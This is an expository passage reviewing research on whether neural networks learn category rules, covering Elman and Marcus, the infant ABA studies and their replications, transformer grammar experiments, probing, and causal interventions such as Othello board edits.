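Elman replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, which separates new features from new uses of familiar words. He considers failures on new features harmless, and compares them with those of cats that grew up without seeing horizontal stripes and failed to develop neurons that respond to them. He adds that infants bring rich perceptual experience to an experiment, while a simulated network usually has only its training data. One-hot coding makes the difficulty especially severe because each word has its own feature. Elman obtained similar clusters with patterns that share features.

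Marcus's paper contains a partial answer to the point about experience. He first trained a network to copy all ten digits, including both values of the last one, and then taught it to reverse strings using even numbers only. The network still didn't extend reversal to the odd numbers, so experience with a feature in one task was not enough for it to generalize over that feature in another.

Elman tested whether a network could use a familiar word in a new position. He built a small language with 1,030 possible sentences and trained the network on 1,000 of them, chosen so that "boy" was never a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network rarely predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to", consistent with the training data. After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" there. By then its hidden states for "boy" clustered with those for the other human nouns, many of which it had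 seen as objects. In this case, the cluster helped the network extend a category rule to a position where it had never seen the word.

With further training on the same sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" in that position. Elman describes this as sensible because a common word's long absence from a position is probably not an accident, just as English speakers never say "she disappeared the ice". But Marcus's formula predicts the same change without any such judgement, since every sentence with another object lowers the output for "boy". The weights that carry "boy" into the network are separate from those that predict it, so a tree of hidden states could still group "boy" with the human nouns after the network had stopped predicting it there.

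Variety in the training data also matters. Elman trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on sets of 20 to 5,000 sentences. The networks trained on larger sets made much better grammatical predictions, even though they saw each sentence less often. Predictions also improved for six words that occurred equally often in every set, because the networks had learned more about other words in their categories.

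Good predictions across many sentences can still come from several partial rules. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained a larger recurrent network on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and found that it chose the correct singular or plural verb for the subject 79.3% of the time. They then retrained it on text in which each sentence ran backwards after a random point, and accuracy across that point was again 79.3%. Accuracy was 75.6% when every word after the point stood for a different word, and 73.2% when one word came 23 times in a row before the sentence resumed. None of the differences was statistically significant.

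Mitchell and Bowers also analysed how the weights store this knowledge and concluded that the network distinguishes singular from plural in individual sentences but lacks "a unified concept of number agreement" across them. The eight-token equivalent would be a network that stores "n1 or n2 after m1" and "n1 or n2 after m2" as unrelated facts but still predicts all eight sequences perfectly.

### Infants, ABA patterns and near-identity

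In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues studied this question in 7-month-old infants. For about two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable sentences that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the sentences followed the unfamiliar pattern. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one.

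The test syllables were all new, so the infants couldn't have used counts of which syllable followed which. In a third experiment, both patterns, AAB and ABB, contained an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar one. Marcus and his colleagues could not reproduce this behaviour with Elman's type of network. Alhama and Zuidema recount in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* that Marcus and his colleagues took this failure as a limitation of every neural network without symbolic operations.

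Network modellers first disputed what the infants had learned. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* argues that a perceptual explanation is simpler and fits a wide range of other data on how infants respond to familiar and unfamiliar stimuli. It supports this with simulations of an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its input and makes larger errors on unfamiliar patterns.

Statistics could also be enough if infants automatically hear whether a syllable repeats the one before. To them, an ABB sentence would be a change followed by a repetition, and an AAB sentence would be a repetition followed by a change, whatever the syllables are. They could then learn the usual order by counting. But they would still have to compare syllables they have never heard before, and counting doesn't explain how they do that.

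Shultz and Bale proposed a network model in 2001 that does learn a comparison. According to *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006), the model reproduces the main features of the infant results and generalises to sentences outside the range of its training examples. An analysis of its internal workings found that it had learned to recognise the duplicate words in a sentence as nearly identical.

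Such a solution is possible when all the syllables share the same input units. Suppose each syllable is a number, with "ga" at 2 and "ti" at 3, and a hidden unit subtracts the third syllable from the first. It gives 0 for "ga ti ga", and the same two weights will also give 0 when a new syllable at 5 fills both positions. With one-hot inputs, the unit would need a separate pair of weights for every syllable. The near-identity result is therefore compatible with Marcus's argument, which concerns features that had no part in training.

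It is less clear whether the model has a variable rule. If the first syllable is at 2 and the third at 2.1, a network that detects near-identity should treat them almost as a repetition, while a rule that requires the same syllable should not. Such near misses would be a better test than more new syllables.

Vilcu and Hadley claimed in 2005 that their simulations showed the model had not really learned the grammars. The 2006 paper replies that these simulations confounded the sentence patterns with particular speech sounds and left out standard statistical tests.

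Marcus limited his argument to networks that train each connection independently, which doesn't describe transformers well. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn a general operation that copies a vector from an earlier position. If the model also uses the same vector to read a token and to predict it, copying the vector for z raises the score for z, even if z is new. But training may have pushed that score so low that copying can't make up for it. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving the symbols new roles in every training sequence, as recent work on algebra has done.

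### How firm the infant result is

The infant experiment has replicated poorly in recent large studies. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* reports a replication with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original method and stimuli. The infants looked equally long at both patterns. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found strong statistical evidence that there was no effect, and only one of their 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* reports that 86 of these infants, tested again six months later, still showed no evidence of learning.

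These results are stronger evidence than three experiments with 16 infants each, although Visser and colleagues note that dozens of smaller studies had replicated or extended the original finding. The results don't prove that infants can't learn such rules, because an infant may notice a pattern without looking longer when it changes. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of infant research methods.

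The dispute about networks doesn't depend on infants, because the formula for weight changes is the same whatever infants do. But there is now less support for the claim that a young child learns from two minutes of speech what these networks cannot. The evidence from adults is less affected. Marcus cites experiments in which people who had learned strings such as GFFFQLLL found it easier to learn a second grammar with the same structure but different letters, as in PXXRTTTT. He and Frank Hong found that Elman's type of network showed no such transfer.

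### When people miss the category rule

People also have trouble with category rules, including those of a grammar almost identical to the running example here. In the 1960s, the psychologist Kirk Smith showed people letter pairs of the forms MN and PQ and asked them to recall them. They wrongly recalled many pairs of the forms MQ and PN. They had learned which letters come first and which come second, but not which first letters go with which second letters.

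Psychologists call this the MN/PQ problem, and Wang and colleagues took the grammar for their transformer from it. Later work, beginning with Martin Braine's in the 1980s, found that learners do much better when some members of each category share another cue, such as a meaning or a sound. If several M words name males and several P words name females, people can use those words to work out the rest of the pattern.

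This error is expected from the counts, because the division between openers and closers is the stronger pattern in the eight-token grammar. A learner that picks up only that pattern will accept m1 q1 as readily as m1 n1. Limited memory for arbitrary pairs would also explain the error, so people may fail for that reason instead.

Human learners are a poor standard for deciding what a network must have understood to solve this task. With enough exposure to the pairs, a network can learn the dependency from distribution alone, whereas people often need help. The network may be using an abstract rule, or it may be much better than people at storing and combining thousands of arbitrary co-occurrences.

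### Tests for concepts drawn from Fodor

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) took a different approach in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, testing networks for each thing a concept has to do. They drew these requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts are symbols that combine into larger concepts and cause thoughts and behaviour. They used images instead of sequences. Each image belonged to one of 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", and each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large image collections.

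The groundedness test measures whether a network's answer depends on the right features of the image. On ordinary images, the networks chose the correct class about 98% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick then gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images and removed the link between colour and class in the test images. The three pretrained networks still chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

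The next test is whether a concept is the same in every combination. Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe to recognise a concept such as a vertical layout in one class, then applied it to classes with other shapes and outlines. Accuracy was around 75% when the probe was trained on only one class for each layout, and higher when it was trained on many. This resembles a held-out combination in a toy grammar, except that here the probe had to generalise. Finding "vertical" in a new class with a probe doesn't show that the network itself would apply a rule there.

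The modularity test removed the direction in the network's output vectors that best distinguished one concept from its alternatives. Afterwards, probes could hardly detect the removed concept but still detected the others. The results were less stable when the method had only one class per concept to learn from.

All five networks failed the causal test of whether the concept that the probe finds contributes to the answer. Removing the information about layout should have left the classifier that names the classes guessing between layouts, but its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. Removing more directions made the classifier worse at everything, including shape and outline.

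Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a separate unit, alongside the layout, shape and outline that define it, and use only that unit to choose the name. A sequence model could likewise store "m1 n1" as a unit, even if a probe can detect M and N perfectly. But limits of the removal method might also explain the result. The method deletes only information that a linear classifier can read. Lovering and Pavlick apply it only to the networks' final vectors, and their main results use a single round of removal.

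The researchers regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for having Fodor's kind of concept. Their classes are plain conjunctions; a "dax", for example, is oval, horizontal and smooth, in no particular order. So the tests leave out structures in which order matters, such as "M before N" and "the third token repeats the first".

Lovering and Pavlick also looked in the networks' earlier layers for the missing causal link between the parts and the class. Layout, shape and outline generally became recognisable in earlier layers than the classes did, as one would expect if the network built the classes from them. On individual images, however, mistakes about the parts mostly did not match mistakes about the class until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

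## When clusters and correct predictions come apart

Clusters are neither sufficient nor necessary for correct predictions, although inferring a rule from clusters assumes that they are both. A network can group m1 with m2 without predicting an N after both, or predict an N after both without having grouped them. Both cases are possible in the eight-token grammar, which is small enough to check by hand.

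The embeddings that illustrated k-means, m1 = (0, 0), m2 = (0, 1), p1 = (4, 0) and p2 = (4, 1), cluster perfectly into M and P. But if the next layer uses only the second number, and predicts an N when it is 0 and a Q when it is 1, the network wrongly predicts a Q after m2 and an N after p1.

If the four tokens instead have perpendicular vectors of length 1, they are all equally far apart and form no clusters. The output layer can have separate weights for each of the four directions, so someone could set them to give n1 and n2 a probability of almost 1/2 each after either m1 or m2. This network would follow the rule on every sequence, including any held-out combination.

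Learning such weights is harder than setting them by hand. If the perpendicular embeddings stay fixed and m2 n2 never occurs in training, what the output layer learns from m1 does not raise the probability of n2 after m2. A network this shallow can extend the rule only if its vectors for m1 and m2 are similar, while a deeper one can make them similar in a later layer. Only experiments can show how often trained networks behave like these hand-made ones.

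### Vectors that belong to no token

In their study of generalization and memorization, Wang and colleagues tested the empty space between embeddings. They trained three transformers, with embeddings of 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, on 80% of the sequences from their 250-token grammar of MN and PQ pairs. They kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network during training), they averaged the embeddings of the 50 M tokens to find the M centre, and did the same for P. They then took 200 evenly spaced points on the line between the two centres:

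x(t) = (1 − t) · (M centre) + t · (P centre), with t from 0 to 1.

The researchers used each point as an artificial token. They inserted it into 128 filler contexts and added up the network's next-token probabilities for all N tokens and, separately, for all Q tokens.

Early in training, points near the M centre favoured N and points near the P centre favoured Q. This pattern appeared by step 550 in the smallest model and by step 300 in the largest. In the smallest model, it lasted until training ended at step 5,000. In the middle one, it weakened somewhat over 500,000 steps. In the largest, it had deteriorated by step 76,000, and eventually even the M centre gave N tokens very little probability. Two more runs of the largest model also showed a weaker and more fragmented pattern late in training.

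Predictions deteriorated less for real tokens. After an M token in a test sequence, the combined probability of the N tokens rose early in training in all three models. It later fell in the two larger models, most in the largest, but stayed above 0.2, which is what N would get from uniform guessing over the five categories. Wang and colleagues conclude that early training shapes whole regions of the space, and that later training increasingly affects only the points where tokens lie.

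The paper doesn't report whether the M tokens still clustered at the end. If they did, a vector in the middle of the cluster broke the rule that the cluster's members still largely followed, so being inside the cluster wasn't enough to ensure that a vector followed the rule. If they didn't, the network still favoured N after M without the cluster.

The failure at the centre may have a simpler cause than the loss of a category. If 50 embeddings are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, their mean has a length of only 0.14 and lies 0.99 from each of them. Fifty perpendicular vectors fit into 128 dimensions but not into 8, so in the largest model the centre may be an input unlike any token. Testing points a short distance from a real M token, in several directions, would better show whether the rule still holds in the surrounding space.

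The smooth change along the line isn't strong evidence for a region either, because the output of such a network changes continuously with its input whatever it has learned. Both centres produced the right predictions early on, although neither was ever an input in training, and this is stronger evidence.

The measurements on real tokens also have a problem. The test sequences contained pairs that were absent from training, but the researchers added up the probabilities of all N tokens instead of looking at the one that completed the pair. On average, about 40 of the 50 N tokens followed each M token in training. A lookup table of those successors would give N tokens a total probability of 1, with none of it on the unseen successors. A network that had learned the category rule would give the ten or so unseen successors a total of about 0.2, so measuring that total would distinguish the network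 from the lookup table.

### How many bits the grammar can justify

The second experiment in the same study is about the probability of whole strings. The grammar has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. A string is a core of the form ABCDE with a U token at either the beginning or the end. There are 100,000 possible cores, and Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 of them, each with every U token in both positions, or one million strings in total.

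The score is the number of bits a model needs to encode a string, −log₂ of the probability it gives that string, minus the number needed by a model that guesses uniformly. Uniform guessing needs 6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that knows the grammar, but not which strings were in the training set, has 2 × 10⁶ equally likely strings to choose from, so it needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits and scores −14.51 bits. On average, a model can't score lower than this from knowledge of the grammar alone, so a lower score on training strings is a sign of memorization.

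For comparison, a model that uses only position scores −9.51, because position narrows each place in the string to two categories, or 20 tokens. A model that has memorized the training set scores −15.51. The training set contains half of all grammatical strings, so memorizing it provides one more bit of information than the grammar alone.

| What the model knows | Score on training strings | Score on held-out strings |
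|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The categories possible in each position | −9.51 | −9.51 |
| The full grammar | −14.51 | −14.51 |
| The list of training strings | −15.51 | Infinitely bad |

In the last row, memorization can improve the score on training strings by at most one bit, but it can worsen the score on held-out strings without limit.

In three transformers of different sizes, the scores on training and held-out strings started near 0 and fell together towards −14.51. This is evidence against the idea that a model starts to generalize only after it has memorized as much as it can. The smallest model then stayed near −14.51 on both. In the two larger models, the score on training strings fell below that level while held-out strings became less probable, and the gap was widest in the largest model. After a million steps, the largest model gave almost every training string a higher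 probability than almost every held-out string. The middle model gave the training string the higher probability in about 88% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

A model can reach −14.51 on held-out strings without forming categories. Only the five-token combination in these strings is new, and each pair of neighbouring tokens inside it occurs in about 500 training cores. A table of which token follows which, plus the tokens that can open a string, therefore also reaches −14.51. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that models must form categories to beat chance on these strings. The first grammar has better held-out material because the pairs themselves are new, and scoring the particular missing N token there would add the second experiment's better measure.

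### Groups that appear early and fade

*Structure Before Collapse* examines how grouping changes over training when each context has only one correct next token. For such data, if balanced, the theory of neural collapse predicts that long training moves all contexts with the same label to one point and spaces the points for different labels equally far apart. Any similarity between "red circle" and "red square" should then disappear.

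The researchers tested this with three invented languages:

1. An input consists of an ID number, a colour token and a shape token, such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle", and the label is "Red_Circle". There are two colours, four shapes and 800 inputs.
2. A sentence template contains a subject and a verb, each from one of ten classes. The two classes together determine which class the final object comes from, and some verb classes are much more common than others.
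3. Sentences have a tree structure, which brackets mark in the input. The last token must belong to the same category as the nearest token that governs it in the tree.

The ID number makes every context in the first two languages unique, but parts of the contexts still repeat. Dark red and light red both occur with the labels for red circles, red squares and so on, so a table of which tokens occur with which labels already groups them.

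To measure grouping, the researchers computed the inner product (a measure of similarity) for every pair of final-layer vectors. They correlated the resulting table with two ideal tables, one based on meaning and one on labels. In the meaning table for the first language, two inputs score 2 if they share colour and shape, 1 if they share one of these and 0 if they share neither. In the label table, two inputs score 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise.

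The correlation with meaning rose early in all three languages and later declined, while the correlation with the label table increased. In the first language, some models correlated almost perfectly with the meaning table. Both the early grouping and the later decline were generally stronger in larger models. The decline was weakest in the tree language, where the blocks for each category were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes through the data.

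These correlations need careful interpretation because the two ideal tables are themselves correlated. In the first language, that correlation is 0.71, so a network that encoded nothing about colour and shape beyond the exact label would still score 0.71 for meaning. To control for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, where such a network would show no grouping by meaning, and still found the rise and fall.

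A much simpler model may explain why the groups form first. It adds up learned vectors for an input's features and rescales the sum to length 1. A training step on a red circle changes the vector for "red", which is also used for red squares, so the representations of red circles and red squares move together. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the first training step has this effect and that the best possible solution depends only on the labels.

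The study doesn't report how accuracy changed during training, and it leaves the connection with generalization to future work. Vectors with the same label moved closer together as training continued, which should make the labels easier to read, so there's no sign that the networks got worse at their training task as the groups faded. But the similarity measurements all come from training inputs, so they don't show whether a network late in training would still label a new red circle correctly or had come to rely on the ID numbers.

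The choice of layer also matters. In the first language, groups by colour and shape could remain visible in earlier and middle layers after they had weakened in the last. This makes sense for a network that follows the rule, since it needs colour and shape to compute the label but only the label to produce its output.

### Structure that a model does not use

Larger models provide the clearest evidence that structure in hidden states is not sufficient. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated everyday words to the squares of a grid or to positions along a line. They gave four open language models a long list of words generated by moving randomly between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the words' hidden states generally came to reflect the grid, with those of neighbouring words closer together.

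The models reliably continued the list with a valid neighbour when they did so immediately. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, after a few formatting tokens. Their hidden states fitted the grid about equally well in both cases, so a worse fit can't explain the difference.

In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "go two squares down" and had to apply it to another word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time. For a one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the list would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule itself does not fully explain the low scores.

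There are two reasons for caution. First, the hidden states for the same words fitted the grid less well when the words occurred in the examples, so the structure had partly disappeared by the time it was needed. Second, Lepori and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over a stretch of text. Averaging alone can make the hidden states of words that follow each other more similar, much as Plate warned Elman. Because the stretch had a fixed length, averaging wouldn't easily explain why the fit improved with longer lists, but it might explain part of the structure that the models didn't use.

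### Algebra with letters that change meaning

In the opposite case, a model solves its task even though its embeddings can't contain the relevant categories. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 small equations. The equations describe groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one and obeys a few laws. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition.

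The model has only 16 letters, which get new meanings at random in every sequence. In one sequence, a, b and c might stand for 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock. Then "bb = c" is true, because 1 + 1 = 2, and so is "ba = b", because 1 + 0 = 1. In the next sequence, a might stand for 2, or for an element of a different group.

Over the whole training set, the letters therefore have almost identical distributional profiles. (One letter never stands for the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as 0 does in addition.) The embeddings have to differ enough for the model to tell the letters apart, but the letters don't belong to stable categories that the embeddings could encode.

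The model nevertheless solved nearly all the problems when the context contained enough equations, even when neither the equation it had to complete nor its reversed form had appeared before. It did about as well on groups of eight elements that were absent from training. Todd and colleagues found that it combined several methods:

- **Copying.** If "bc = a" has already appeared, the model repeats the answer. It also tries the reversed equation, "cb = a".
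- **Recognizing the identity.** "ba = b" reveals that a changes nothing, so the answer to "ca =" is c. One part of the model raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity.
- **Cancellation.** To complete "bc =", the model collects the letters that belong to the same group, a, b and c. In a group, combining b with different elements must give different results. "bb = c" therefore rules out c and "ba = b" rules out b, which leaves a.

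To separate these methods, the researchers built test sequences that one particular method could solve. With 50 equations in the context, the model scored 99% on the identity sequences and 97% on cancellation. It scored only 60% when it had to chain equations using the associative law, (xy)z = x(yz), and 40% with 200 equations.

The model's use of cancellation extended to quasigroups, which allow cancellation but need not be associative. When copying was impossible, its overall accuracy on quasigroups was at most 50%, but it reached about 100% on the problems where cancellation leaves only one answer. This is good evidence that the model learned a rule that doesn't depend on particular letters or on the groups in the training data.

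Other parts of the model match correct rules less closely. In some groups, the order of the elements matters, so "bc" and "cb" can have different answers. The copying component usually promoted the answer to the reversed equation anyway, and its top choice was correct only 32.5% of the time on such sequences.

The model has clusters in its hidden states rather than in its embeddings. At the equals sign in the last layer, the vectors for questions that contain the identity are separate from the rest, whichever letter stands for it. When the researchers pushed other questions' vectors towards the identity cluster, the model answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow rules without clusters of embeddings, though it may still need clusters somewhere.

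Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, gave every token a new random vector in each sequence instead of a fixed embedding. Huang proves that such a model can approach the true next-token probabilities as the context grows, and reports that it deciphered English text in which each symbol had been replaced with another.

### Choosing checkpoints and layers

An embedding plot can miss a rule even when every token has a fixed role. In Wang and colleagues' 250-token grammar, as in the eight-token one, what follows an N token is no different from what follows a Q token. A plot of the input embeddings might therefore merge N and Q, even though the network follows both rules perfectly and distinguishes them in the output vectors it uses to score the next token.

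Where the categories appear also depends on which parts of the network can learn. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) reports that word embeddings grouped by topic even when only the embedding layer was trainable. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), the embeddings are instead fixed vectors made from images of the written tokens. They cluster prominently by token length, so any grouping by meaning has to arise in later layers. The embedding clusters therefore reveal nothing about what the model learned. Showing the embeddings, a middle layer and the last layer together would guard against being misled by such clusters or by the loss of grouping near the output.

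A single checkpoint can mislead because a model learns different abilities at different times. Todd and colleagues found that their model first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group, and then how to copy. It learned to recognize the identity and to use cancellation later, and learned the associative law last. A checkpoint from the copying stage would understate what this kind of model can learn, and the model's success on equations it could solve by copying would make it seem to have learned more than it had.

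Checkpoints also have to be close enough together to show the pattern forming. In Wang and colleagues' largest model, the pattern between the M and P centres formed within 300 steps, so saving the network every 1,000 steps would miss this.

Each checkpoint needs a score on held-out sequences as well as a plot, because a change in the geometry can mean different things. Late in training, the M centre stopped predicting N in Wang and colleagues' largest model, and the model's predictions on test sequences also got worse. The groups by colour and shape also weakened late in training in *Structure Before Collapse*, but those networks may simply have been completing the separation of their labels. Without held-out scores, we can't tell whether they could still apply the rule.

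## Testing whether the model uses the clusters

Plots of a network's vectors and held-out scores can't show whether the arrangement of the vectors contributes to the network's predictions. To test this, an experimenter has to change a hidden state and see whether the output changes as expected, which is called a model intervention. When an intervention succeeds, researchers often call the clusters "causal", a word that has two meanings here.

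### Two meanings of "causal"

Intervening on a network's hidden state tests whether that state is causal in the sense that changing it changes the network's output. It doesn't test whether the network has causal knowledge, that is, whether it represents what causes what in the world that produced its data.

A program that tosses a coin to choose between "M then N" and "P then Q" produces each sequence as often as a program in which M causes N, so training on either program's output could produce the same network. Changing M to P inside that network would change its prediction from N to Q whichever program wrote the training text, even though M causes N in only one of them.

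The "causal" condition that Li and colleagues set for world models concerns only the network's output, and they leave the modelling of actions and their effects to future work. One of their examples is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this unit at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The unit controlled the tone but didn't determine each character, so it explained only part of the output. In the eight-token grammar, the category of the first token determines all the probabilities for the second, so a category variable could explain that prediction completely.

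### Swapping M for P

Suppose a network's hidden state after the opening token consists of two numbers, one for the category and one for the individual token:

m1 = (1, 1), m2 = (1, −1), p1 = (−1, 1), p2 = (−1, −1).

The output layer gives each N token a score of 3 times the first number and each Q token a score of −3 times the first number. It rules out all other tokens. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so after m1 the two N tokens have a combined probability of e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) = 0.998. The intervention then has four steps:

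1. Run the network on p2 and save the hidden state, (−1, −1).
2. Run it on m1 and pause at the same layer, where the state is (1, 1).
3. Replace the first number with the saved one, which gives (−1, 1).
4. Let the network finish. The Q tokens now have a combined probability of 0.998.

In a trained network, the category is usually spread over many numbers. The experimenter therefore has to find a direction that encodes it, such as the line from the average M state to the average P state, and replace only the part of the state along that direction. Replacing the whole state with the one for p2 would prove little, because the network would then give its usual answer for p2 whether or not it had learned any category.

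A probe can read a category from a part of the state that has no effect on the output. Suppose the state has a third number that always equals the first, and the output layer uses only the third. The tokens cluster perfectly by category, and a probe can read the category from the first number, but changing that number doesn't change the output. This negative result doesn't show that the network ignores the category, because the network uses the copy in the third number.

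### What the controls rule out

A change in the prediction is informative only if other changes of similar size do not have the same effect. For the state after m1, the main comparisons are:

| Change to the state after m1 | Prediction if the network uses the category |
|---|---|
| Category part from p1 or p2 | Changes from N to Q |
| Category part from m2 | Stays at N |
| Everything except the category part from p1 or p2 | Stays at N |
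| Shift of the same size in a random direction | Usually stays at N |

Unrelated predictions should also stay the same. After the change from M to P, for example, q1 and q2 should still be equally likely, and the network shouldn't start predicting an opening token.

The swap above moves the state by a distance of 2. A random shift of the same length also changes the prediction from N to Q a third of the time when the state has only two numbers, and about 2% of the time when it has 16. One random direction is therefore a poor control, and the experimenter should try many.

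Even a swap that passes these controls doesn't prove that the network has a single category variable. In the earlier network whose four opening tokens have perpendicular vectors and form no clusters, the output layer has learned a separate fact for each token. If the experimenter takes the line from the average M vector to the average P vector and replaces the part of m1's vector along that line with the corresponding part of a P token's vector, the result is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The prediction changes completely from N to Q, as it did in the network with a category number.

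A stricter test, which distinguishes the two networks, is to find the direction from m1 and p1 alone and apply it to a different token, m2. The prediction after m2 then changes to Q in the network with a category number, whereas N and Q become equally likely in the network with four separate facts.

Another difficulty is that the network never produces the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often create such unnatural states in practice. Three popular kinds of intervention, including shifts along the difference between two averages, moved hidden states away from those the networks naturally produce, even when the output changed as intended. An intervention might therefore change the output through a route in the network that ordinary inputs never use.

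An experimenter should also check how much of the effect comes from the embeddings. In a small experiment from 2026, transformers were trained on sequences of neighbouring places in London, Manhattan and Boston. Transplanting the hidden state from another sequence made a network continue as if it were at the other place, with an effect of 0.94 over the baseline. About 0.74 of that was already present in the embedding table, before any layer had run. Most of the effect therefore came from fixed vectors that reflect which places occur together, so it is little evidence that the layers work out a map from the route.

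### Swapping objects in masked scenes

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, tried several of these controls. They trained small transformers to fill in hidden tokens on a board, which is a simplified picture with objects on a uniform background. Each object was a fixed arrangement of nine tokens. The same token could occur in several objects, so a token's embedding couldn't identify its object. In the attention layers, where the network combines information from different places on the board, the hidden states of tokens from the same object moved closer together.

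The researchers then took two boards with the same layout, one containing object A and the other object B, and hid the token at the same place in each object. They swapped some of the 64 numbers between the two tokens' hidden states, starting with the numbers that best distinguished A from B. In the two cases they describe in detail, swapping the top 10 to 20 numbers was enough to make the network fill in B's token on A's board. With randomly chosen numbers, they had to swap about 40 on average.

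The swap might have worked by carrying over the identity of B's hidden token, even if the network had no category for B. To test this, the researchers ranked the numbers by how well they encoded token identity instead, and the effect was much weaker. They also took the replacement values from an average over many tokens of B, which obscures any single token's identity, and the effect was only slightly weaker. These controls are good evidence that the network used object membership.

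A probe could read object membership almost perfectly from the first attention layer onwards, but swaps on a single token worked best around the last attention layer. At earlier layers, swaps worked much better when the researchers changed all of the object's tokens together. When they changed only one, later layers could apparently repair it using the object's other tokens. The network may therefore use the category at a layer even if changing one token there has little effect.

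The researchers also looked for directions that combined several numbers in the network's state. When the network could be misled at all, changing the state along one such direction was often enough, whereas the earlier method had to change 18 numbers on average. The category was therefore much simpler than the count of affected numbers suggests.

### A counter that had no effect

The sparse autoencoders that Menon and colleagues trained on invented languages gave the opposite result. Like the adjective feature, a feature from another of their languages hardly affected the network's output. That language consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the expressions it applies to, so "add 2 3" is complete but "add 2" needs one more expression. The feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed, so it looks like part of a counter.

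If the network used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing the feature on should make it finish after one more expression. The researchers set the feature to its largest value, to zero, and to the negative of its largest value on four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The network wrote the required number of expressions every time.

The network must keep track of the count in some form, because more than 99% of the strings it generates are valid. Other features may contain the same information, just as the three-number state contains a spare copy of the category. The experiment therefore shows that this feature doesn't control the count, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a counter. Menon and colleagues propose training autoencoders to favour features that affect the output. In preliminary tests, this often produced features that were both readable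 and effective.

### Othello with different rules

The best-known interventions of this kind, recounted in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026), use the board game Othello, in which players enclose lines of their opponent's pieces to change their colour. A team led by Kenneth Li trained a transformer only on lists of moves and found that probes could read the board from its hidden states. Changing those states shifted the network's predictions towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear directions were enough if the probe labelled pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. But another group found that such edits could fail in late layers and in shallow networks, even where probes could easily read the board.

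Brodjian and colleagues investigated when this happens by training the same transformer architecture on four versions of the game. Some versions let players place a piece next to any piece of their own colour, and some leave enclosed pieces unchanged. After 20 moves, they picked one piece and shifted the hidden state along the probe's directions, either until the probe classified that piece as the other colour or only part of the way there.

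The edit score is +1 if the model's predictions match the legal moves on the altered board and −1 if they match those on the original board. Without an edit, the score was between −0.93 and −0.98. Readability is 1 if a linear probe makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than guessing the most common content of each square.

| Rules | Readability from hidden states | Readability from the list of moves | Edit score |
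|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 |
| Easier placement | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 |
| Easier placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no colour changes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The two middle edit scores varied noticeably between training runs, but the board was clearly easiest to read in the version where the edit did almost nothing. In that version, every game fills the same checkerboard, so each square always gets the same colour and the network never has to store colour separately from position. A probe reads the board perfectly even from an untrained network.

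The eight-token grammar has a similar case, because the same tokens can follow N and Q. A hidden state that still contains a trace of the previous token can separate N from Q perfectly, but changing N to Q at that point should have no effect on the next prediction. An experimenter should test a category that the next prediction depends on.

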